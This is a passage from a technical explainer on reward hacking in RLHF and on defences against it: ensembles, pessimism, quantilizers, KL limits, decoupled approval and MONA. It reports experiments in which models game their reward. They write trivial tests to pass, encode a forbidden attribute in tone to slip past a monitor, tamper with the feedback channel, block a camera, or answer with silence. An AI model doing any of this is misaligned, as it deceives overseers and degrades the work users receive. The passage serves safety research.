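The developer usually trains all the models on the same comparisons but starts each from different random numbers, so that they fit the data in slightly different ways. Every model then scores every answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning k scores into one reward:

mean: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

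worst case: the lowest of r₁, r₂, …, rₖ

variance-penalized: mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it is large when the models disagree. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer.

Suppose that five models score three of the answers from the earlier invented example, and that only one of the five overrates the odd text:

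| Answer | Quality | Five models' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering | 3 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | **7** | **7** | **7** |
| Odd text | 1 | 8, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | −1.7 |

The faulty model alone would pick the odd text. All three rules rank the odd text below the honest answer, so the defense works. But the flattering answer now wins, as it did with the perfect model, because all five models learned from people who overrate flattering answers.

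The rules make sense only if the models use the same scale. A Bradley–Terry model learns only the differences between answers to the same request, so one model could score every answer to a request ten points higher than another. The lowest score would then always come from the same model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

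### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They imagine an opponent who tries to make an answer look bad by giving more weight to the lower scores, but who pays a price for departing from what the ensemble believes. The reward is the lowest average score the opponent can reach, with the price added:

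reward = −w × log(average of e^(−r/w))

Here w sets how heavily the opponent is penalized for departing from the ensemble's beliefs. When w is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing, and the reward is the mean. As w approaches zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expression equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2w, which is the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2w).

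For the odd text in the table, the expression gives 2.04 when w is 10, 0.98 when w is 1, and 0.16 when w is 0.1. The variance-penalized rule with λ = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1, but it gives −1.7, which is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models could justify such a value. The penalty is too large because the scores are far from normally distributed. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance-penalized rule as the default for small ensembles, with λ set to 1/(2w) instead of tuned by hand.

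Changing both minus signs to plus signs gives a formula that raises uncertain scores. With w = 1, the odd text would get 6.4. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't require pessimism. Pessimism makes sense because the agent's search favors answers that some model overrates.

### What ensembles achieved in experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with Gao and colleagues' method, using a gold model with seven billion parameters in place of people. Most of their tests used ensembles of five proxies with 44 million parameters each. In some runs they reversed a random 25% of the training labels, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate.

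When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell with the worst-case or variance-penalized rules, but it did fall with the mean rule when the labels were noisy, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the average.

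Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. The two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. The models' disagreement helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the mean score, but rose only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved toward answers that only some of the models overrated.

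These models started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting values of the small part that outputs the score. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether deeper differences would help. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, making 25 for each task and model size. The reward models learned from real human preferences in two of the three tasks.

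The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on comparisons left out of training. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers.

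The researchers had either a single reward model or an ensemble pick the best summary from a set, then had a larger reward model compare it with one from the unoptimized policy. The larger model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single model had picked it, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining. A separate language model that hadn't seen the preference data also favored ensembles, but it detected more overoptimization after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble can share its mistakes.

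Even the most varied ensembles failed in obvious ways. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers. The individual models rewarded these habits too, so averaging them didn't help.

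People in the data had preferred slightly longer summaries, so the doubled length exaggerated a real preference. The lists were about as common among the answers people rejected as among those they chose, so they were probably a model-only error shared by several of the models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data but underestimate it far from the data, where all the models may extend a pattern in the same wrong direction.

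Using several models also takes more computation, since each has to score every answer. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train a reward model with eight parallel subnetworks, then merge them into a single ordinary network. In tests with one small language model, two of the method's three versions generally reached higher gold scores than four-model ensembles did under any of the three rules. But the gold scores still fell after their peak, and the gold model had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

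### Why adding more models stops helping

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can achieve. Suppose that each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error in the judges' mean score then has variance

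σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is σ² × (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.6σ². Adding judges shrinks the 1/J term, but the other term approaches ρ, so no number of judges can bring the variance below 0.5σ². The remainder is *common-mode error*, which averaging can't remove because the judges share it.

Afrin and Shihab then ask how much a search can exploit the remaining error. Suppose that an agent produces K candidates and the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. If the errors average zero for each request and their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of at most

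√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. The table compares this limit for one judge and for several ensembles. The last column shows how many candidates it takes to reach the limit that one judge has at 1,000.

| Judges | Variance of the error | Limit with 1,000 candidates | Candidates needed to reach 3.7σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | σ² | 3.7σ | 1,000 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 2.9σ | 100,000 |
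| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 2.6σ | 1,000,000 |
| Five, unrelated errors | 0.2σ² | 1.7σ | 10¹⁵ |

Five correlated judges allow a search 100 times as wide for the same limit on the overstatement. An unlimited number of them allows a search only ten times wider than that, while five judges with unrelated errors would allow a practically endless one. A developer therefore gains much more from making the judges different than from adding similar ones. The actual overstatement may be much smaller than the limit. The limits wouldn't hold for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

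*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the trained policy when a developer averages n reward models produced by the same process. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches the level the policy would reach if trained on the average of all the models the process could produce, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But if the process always produces models that overrate flattery, the policy learns to flatter, and a larger ensemble only makes this more reliable.

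Afrin and Shihab also compared ensembles on school mathematics problems, where the judges picked from 32 candidate answers per problem, each either right or wrong. On average, a panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge and overstated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the judges picked correct answers detectably more often than the plain mean. The model writing the answers was weak and only about 3% of them were correct, which limited how well any method could do.

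### How similar real judges are

The value of an ensemble depends heavily on the correlation, and real language models have a high one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel is

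J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

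Kohli measured these model errors against what most people said, so people as a group did not make them. Agreement among models therefore doesn't rule out an error that only models make.

Choosing models from different developers may do little to prevent shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. How often two models err together also depends on how often each one errs, so switching to a partner from another family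 can bring no benefit if the new partner is less accurate.

Progress in AI may make this harder. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Replacing every member of an ensemble with a better model will probably reduce errors overall, but all the members may share a larger fraction of the errors that remain.

### Errors that the scores can't reveal

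Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that averaging doesn't remove. Suppose all five models score the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 7. These scores may be right, or the honest answer may deserve 7 and the flattering one 5, in which case every model underrates the honest answer by two points and overrates the flattering one by two. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on the scores can distinguish them.

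The general proof takes the same step with any amount h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. It adds h to each answer's quality and subtracts h from every judge's error. Each score is quality plus error, plus a constant for each judge and request, so the scores stay the same. But the judges' shared errors change, and which answer is best may change too.

Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't have in common. If the judges make no constant errors of their own on a request, the average squared distance of their scores from the mean is expected to be

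σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the disagreement among the judges is 0.4σ² and the error left in their mean is 0.6σ². The two always add up to σ². If the correlation rises to 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08σ² and the error in the mean grows to 0.92σ², so the ensemble looks more certain even though its mean is less reliable.

Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a weakness that every member learned from people. If the people whose judgments the models were trained on overrate flattery, the models will all learn to overrate it too, and the more accurate they are, the more closely they will agree about it. Disagreement can reveal errors that people don't make, but only if some members make them and others don't. It can't reveal one that all the members share, such as overrating lists.

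The proof leaves room for methods that use more than the scores. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check alone could establish that at least 11% were. But the check misses models that are consistently wrong, for example those that accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller. A reward model biased toward flattery makes this kind of consistent error, because it favors the flattering letter however the question is asked.

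Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors on the models' internal activity to find false claims that both models had accepted. Given one such claim and one that both had correctly accepted, the best detector ranked the false one as more suspicious about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to 64–66%. The detector needed labeled examples of true and false claims. A developer looking for weaknesses copied from the human judge would need similar labels from someone who doesn't share those weaknesses.

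A developer can also compare the ensemble with an outside standard, but the standard's own errors can mislead. Afrin and Shihab show that if the developer treats one stronger model as the truth, that model's random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two standards with unrelated errors would solve this. When Afrin and Shihab compared two models for this purpose, the models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended requests. Models may therefore be least useful as a standard for tasks that have no answer key, such as judging a cover letter.

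### When people disagree with one another

Disagreement among models is different from disagreement among people. Suppose half of job seekers like informal letters and half dislike them. Five models with plenty of data would all predict an even split and give informal and formal letters the same score, so the ensemble would agree even though people don't. But if nobody in the data had seen a letter written as a comic strip, the five models might score it very differently, even if all job seekers would reject it.

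An ensemble is meant to measure the second kind of ignorance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, uses the spread of an ensemble's estimates to measure what the system hasn't learned, and attributes a wide spread to sparse data or conflicting signals. People can produce conflicting signals, so the measure mixes the two kinds of disagreement when data is limited. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the models disagreed much more from the start when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

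Those reversed labels were also a crude stand-in for human disagreement, because real differences in taste don't average out as random mistakes do. Hahami and colleagues note that the usual way of collecting training data records only which answer won, so a pair that people prefer by 51 to 49 can look the same as one they prefer by 99 to 1. To tell such pairs apart, a developer needs several people's verdicts on the same pair, as in the data Kohli used, or a record of how confident each person was.

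If the models disagree because they have too little data, more labels will help, and it makes sense to avoid the output until the developer has them. If they disagree because people want different things, the developer has to decide whose preference counts or let users choose, since more labels won't resolve the disagreement.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A developer can also be pessimistic with a single reward model by lowering the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so a larger error indicates a less familiar answer. The researchers subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score.

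They tested this on three sets of reasoning problems by choosing among up to 512 answers from a small language model. The network had learned only from answers to the first set, GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Problems | Reward model, best result at any number of answers | Reward model, 512 answers | Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
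|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | **81.1** | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | **11.9** |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | **22.1** |

With the penalty, wider search on GSM8K improved results instead of worsening them. On the harder sets, the penalty worked best without the reward model, whose scores had come to do more harm than good when choosing among so many answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also ignored the required answer format, so some of the improvement may have come from favoring answers in the usual format.

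This method can catch an error that an ensemble would miss. If five models all overrate the same odd text, they don't disagree, but this method can still detect that the text is unfamiliar. The method doesn't protect against flattery, because flattering answers are common in ordinary data.

Caution at one stage of training may also fail to protect the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model on recorded preferences, each held more or less closely to its starting behavior. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and measured its accuracy on school mathematics. Their damage measure adds up the periods when the ensemble's score had improved more than accuracy, relative to where each began. Damage rose from 31.1 for the least conservative version to 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8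 for the most conservative.

The evidence for this paradox is weak, because it comes from three conservatism settings, one task and one family of models. For most of the training, the score improved less than accuracy did, at times by a very large margin in the least conservative run, and the measure of damage excludes those periods. Changing the conservatism setting also changed the strength of the KL penalty in the later stage, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the earlier stage. Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and therefore easier to push toward the ensemble's errors. But they measured almost the same variety in all three versions, and the proof in their appendix implies that conservatism should increase it. The experiment doesn't establish that pessimism backfires, but it does give a reason to test the whole sequence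 of training.

### Good answers that pessimism rejects

A clearer drawback of pessimism is that it can reject excellent answers that are unfamiliar. Suppose the assistant writes an unusual letter with a quality of 8. The five models were trained on little like it and score it 11, 9, 8, 7 and 5. The mean rule gives it 8, so it beats the flattering answer, which scores 7. The worst-case rule gives it 5 and the variance-penalized rule gives it 6, so both select the flattering answer, and the user gets an answer of quality 3 instead of 8.

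Pessimism favored flattery here because the models all overrated it by the same amount. The penalty depends on disagreement between the models, so it doesn't apply to an error they all share, but it does lower the score of a good answer they disagree about. A pessimistic rule can therefore protect users from odd text and still steer an agent toward exploiting weaknesses the models copied from humans.

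The experiments show some of this drawback. Eisenstein and colleagues found the worst-case rule inferior to the others overall. Hahami and colleagues explain that it discards all but the lowest score, which hurts when an ensemble is small or its members are alike. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that keep the whole range of chosen answers close to the typical one, because these also exclude better answers that are slightly unusual.

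How many good answers the penalty rejects depends on its strength, λ. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, but they had a gold model to check against. A developer without one can see that a stronger penalty rejects more answers, but needs people to judge a sample of the rejected answers to estimate how many were good.

A developer could make disagreement more informative by training some of the models on different people. Models of recruiters would probably give the flattering letter a lower score than models of job seekers, so the ensemble would no longer agree about it. But the ensemble would also disagree wherever the two groups want different things. For example, a job seeker may want to mention an employment gap that recruiters would rather not read about. A variance penalty would lower the score in both cases, although only the flattery is a mistake.

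## Imitating a modeled person instead of maximizing predicted approval

Ensembles and pessimism change the scores, but the agent still searches for the highest-scoring answer. A developer can restrict the search instead. For example, an assistant with a model of a careers adviser can predict what letter the adviser would write, and write that letter. Or it can predict how the adviser would rate each possible letter, and choose the one with the highest predicted rating. Only the second use rewards the assistant for finding the model's mistakes.

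### Copying the person or pleasing them

An imitator gives each answer about as often as the model predicts the person would. In the earlier invented example, the honest answer had a quality of 5, the flattering one 3 and the odd text 1. Suppose the adviser would give the honest answer 75% of the time, the flattering one 25% of the time and the odd text never, but the model wrongly predicts the odd text once in 10,000 answers. An imitator will then produce it that often, and its answers will have an average quality of about 4.5, almost exactly the same as the adviser's. If the model also gives the odd text its top score, an agent that maximizes the predicted rating will produce that text every time, for an average quality of 1.

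An imitator's losses are proportional to how often the model wrongly predicts that the person would give a bad answer. But if the model greatly overestimates approval for one answer, a maximizer can give that answer every time, even if a person would rarely give it.

This advantage depends on how the developer trains the imitator. An imitator trained to predict recorded answers gains nothing from finding a judge's mistakes. But if the developer trains it against a second model that classifies answers as the imitator's or a person's, it can gain by exploiting that model. The user simulator that learned to game a flawed measure of naturalness had this problem.

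Imitation also limits what the assistant can achieve. The assistant will rarely write a better letter than the adviser could, and it will flatter the job seeker a quarter of the time because the adviser does. A maximizer can do better because people often recognize a good letter they couldn't have written. But it has to find such a letter, and its judge has to be able to tell that the letter is good.

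### Letting the present person judge the plan

Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. At each step, such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues built training algorithms on this idea in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

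Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, compared this in 2018 to a way of stopping an agent from rewriting its own goals. An agent that wants its utility function (its internal measure of success) to return a high number can simply replace the function with one that returns higher numbers. If the agent judges the replacement by its current function, the plan scores badly. Similarly, an agent that wants a person's future approval can get it by brainwashing them. If the person judges that plan before being brainwashed, they will reject it, even though they would approve of everything afterwards.

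An agent may consider far more plans than anyone could read, so in practice a learned model has to judge them in the person's place. Approval direction then removes the reward for changing the judge, but the agent's search still favors plans that the model overrates. Approval direction also limits the agent to plans whose merits the modeled person can understand.

A plan's description can manipulate the model that evaluates it. If the agent searches over long descriptions of plans, it may find one that would persuade the modeled person to approve of almost anything. The real person never reads the description and so isn't manipulated, but the agent still carries out a plan that was approved for bad reasons. This is less likely when the model judges one action at a time.

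Christiano suggested also applying approval to the agent's own reasoning. The agent would choose each step of its thinking according to whether the person would approve of it, and a person wouldn't approve of a search for plans that they would overrate. But predictions of approval for reasoning steps can also be wrong. Unless they are more reliable than predictions about actions, this only moves the errors from the agent's choice of actions to its choice of reasoning steps.

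One argument that such agents are possible comes from human pride. A student may refuse to fake a result because a teacher they admire would be appalled by the idea, even if the teacher would never find out. The student imagines the teacher's judgment of a plan before acting on it, and so would reject a plan to fool the real teacher. This shows that a mind can work this way, but not how to build an AI system that does. It also doesn't explain what would correct the student if the imagined teacher approved of something harmful.

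### Sampling from the top fraction

A developer can also choose a point between copying and maximizing. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions a person might take by their predicted score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, so actions common among people remain common within that fraction. With q = 1 it is an imitator, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that people might take. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximizing agent.

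Restricting the choice to a fraction q can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was. If each action has some hidden cost that is never negative, then

expected cost ≤ base cost / q

where the base cost is the average cost of the person's own actions. Suppose that a person causes a serious accident with one action in 1,000, and count each accident as a cost of 1. The base cost is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, or one accident in ten actions. The quantilizer reaches this limit only if every action that causes an accident ranks in the top 1%. A maximizer has no such limit and might cause an accident every time.

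A developer can approximate this quantilizer by drawing 1,000 letters from an imitator, scoring them and sending a random one of the top ten. Best-of-n, which sends the highest-scoring of n letters, has a similar guarantee because a bad letter can win only if it is drawn. With 100 letters, the expected harm is also at most 100 times that of sending a single letter from the imitator. Training a model to act as a quantilizer directly is harder, and a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls it an open problem.

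The table applies different values of q to the adviser's answers. The model scores the honest answer 5, the flattering answer 7 and the odd text 8.

| Method | Odd text | Flattering | Honest | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.01% | 25% | 75% | **4.5** |
| q = 0.5 | 0.02% | 50% | 50% | 4.0 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 3.0 |
| q = 0.001 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Maximization | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

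Quantilizing protects the user well from the odd text, which people would almost never write, but not from flattery, which is common among people and also scores well. Even at q = 0.1, the assistant flatters the user nearly every time. The guarantee still holds, since flattery is only four times as common as before, but flattery was already common enough for that increase to ruin the results. Imitation does best here partly because the example contains no letter better than the adviser's honest one. If it contained a better one, a smaller q could help the assistant find it.

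The choice of q also determines how much the assistant can gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top hundredth averages 2.67. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds about 0.9 standard deviations to the average score but raises the limit on expected harm tenfold. The gain in quality will be smaller if part of each score is error.

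MIRI acknowledges that the guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If a harmful plan takes two steps and the agent quantilizes each with q = 0.01, the plan can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. The agent could quantilize whole plans instead, but the developer would then need a good model of what people do over long periods.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much the score can underrate an action. Without that limit, a quantilizer might discard ordinary actions that matter a great deal for reasons the score leaves out, and only pure imitation has any guarantee.

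Carey then tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning. A standard reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Carey trained the quantilizers on only the top-scoring fraction of recordings of people playing. They got better true results than the standard agent in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only one of the three for which the theory provided a guarantee. A guarantee against large losses doesn't ensure an improvement, and a quantilizer also has fewer recordings to learn from than an imitator.

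### Why a KL penalty is a weaker limit

The usual KL penalty also keeps a policy near human-like behavior. With it, the policy maximizes

average score − c × KL divergence from the reference policy

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/c), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A quantilizer multiplies no probability by more than 1/q, but this multiplier grows without limit as the score rises or the penalty weakens.

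With the same three answers, the policy gives the odd text about 6% of the time at c = 0.2 and 90% of the time at c = 0.1. A developer who halves the penalty to get slightly better scores could therefore turn an occasional fault into a nearly constant one.

Heavy-tailed errors, the occasional enormous overestimates discussed earlier, make the problem worse because the larger the error, the less a policy has to change to exploit it. Suppose that one answer in a million is overrated by 1,000 points and one in a trillion by a million points. A policy can raise its average score by ten points by giving the first kind of answer 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Giving the second kind once in 100,000 answers gains the same ten points at a divergence of about 0.00015.

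Kwa and colleagues don't think training will always find such policies. With an ordinary penalty, they think the policy is more likely to move far from the reference, and quality may then rise too. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once the score is high, a policy under a cap can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, so they expect quality to end up close to where it started. A developer can avoid the heavy-tailed failure by setting a maximum score, though an exploit could still reach it.

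### Close to the model but far from the person

Even a strict KL limit can fail if the reference is a learned imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why with a simple case in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the adviser never sends a letter to the job seeker's current employer, but the imitator gives this action a probability of 0.5%. The imitator is still a good model of the adviser, since the KL divergence of the adviser's behavior from the imitator's is only about 0.005. A policy that acts exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the adviser, because the policy sometimes sends a letter that the adviser never would.

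Training an imitator fits its predictions to what the person did, but doesn't ensure that it rules out everything the person would refuse to do, especially in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove a strong version of this for an idealized predictor that gives weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on simpler ones. When something unprecedented happens, this predictor can't rule out that the person will start following some simple rule they have never followed before. An agent can wait for such an event and then switch to a simple plan with a nearly maximal score. The switch adds modestly to the agent's KL divergence from the predictor, and continuing the plan adds little more.

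More data barely helps, because the penalty for switching depends on how simply one can describe the reward and the unprecedented event, and not directly on how much data the predictor has received. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complicated, but extremely slowly.

No real language model is such a predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a similar failure could occur in practice. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat, and another model rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The student and the reference policy were both Mixtral, an openly available language model. They limited the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy to 10 or 20 over the whole chat.

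With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student answered with silence, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the rest. With a budget of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teacher over the budget-20 teacher 89% of the time and over the budget-10 teacher 85% of the time.

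A KL divergence of about 10 is enough for a policy to always act in a way that the reference model of people does only once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they conclude that the policy was probably farther from people than from the model. Spreading the same KL budget over a longer chat didn't make the silences less common, so a low KL divergence per word can be misleading.

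They propose a different imitator that keeps several plausible theories of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that under one theory the adviser would phone an employer 90% of the time and write 10% of the time, and under another, 70% and 30%. The imitator phones 70% of the time, writes 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If one of the theories is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a policy that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person.

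Asking for help interrupts the work, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the requests become rare over time. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend using one where a mistake would be catastrophic, because the ensemble might not include the correct theory.

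### Separating the feedback from the action

A developer who wants to keep a live judge can instead change which action the judge's feedback reinforces. In *decoupled approval*, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the judge about the other, and training uses only that answer.

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 points to whatever rating comes next. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent carries out each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 points to the rating of whichever action the agent asks about. Honest work then gets 6 and tampering gets 5, so training favors honest work even though many of the ratings are false.

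Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push apart. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was nearly perfect except that it ignored tampering. The last two agents in the table received their feedback through a channel they couldn't tamper with.

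| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation, protected channel | 8% | 14.0 |
| True rewards, protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with approval of single actions. Agents trained this way had no incentive to seek out the blocks, but still moved any they came across. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that couldn't gain from tampering. The decoupled agent earned 7% less than that agent, which is a small loss for the protection it gives.

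The proof of this result assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise their own ratings. Flattery is probably one of these. A job seeker who comes to depend on praise will rate warm replies higher without rating corrections any higher, so asking about a separately sampled reply still rewards warmth. Decoupling therefore works better against a broken rating device than against a change in a person's tastes.

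### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, restrict how far ahead training can look. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods give each action credit as follows:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be

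MONA doesn't reward an action for what the agent later achieves with it. If the assistant spends a month making the job seeker dependent so that they rate it highly the next month, the first month's replies get no credit for those later ratings. The assistant can still learn long plans, but only if an overseer can see why each step is worth taking.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

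In the second, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Its decisions scored higher than the finances alone would have allowed. The MONA model didn't do this and scored about as well as the finances alone allowed.

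The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn twice the reward. The MONA agent didn't block the camera, but agents that optimized over more steps were more likely to block it.

The overseer in these experiments didn't need to recognize the exploits, because MONA removed the reward for setting them up to use later. The monitor never detected the hidden nationality, for example.

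### Exploits that fit within one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that are rewarded immediately. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply, and an agent can still mislead the overseer about the action under review. MONA removes the incentive for gradual influence, but shared error and model-only error remain within each step.

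The developer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. For the job seeker's assistant, a single reply might be small enough. Running the whole job search would be too large a step, because the assistant could do all its grooming within it.

The overseer also has to avoid using real outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of a frozen copy of the model making the decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in its text, this time for the frozen copy to use. This result conflicts with the earlier remedy of showing simulated shoppers how their purchases turned out. That remedy exposes a false claim in a single reply, but it can also reward a longer scheme that makes the outcome look good.

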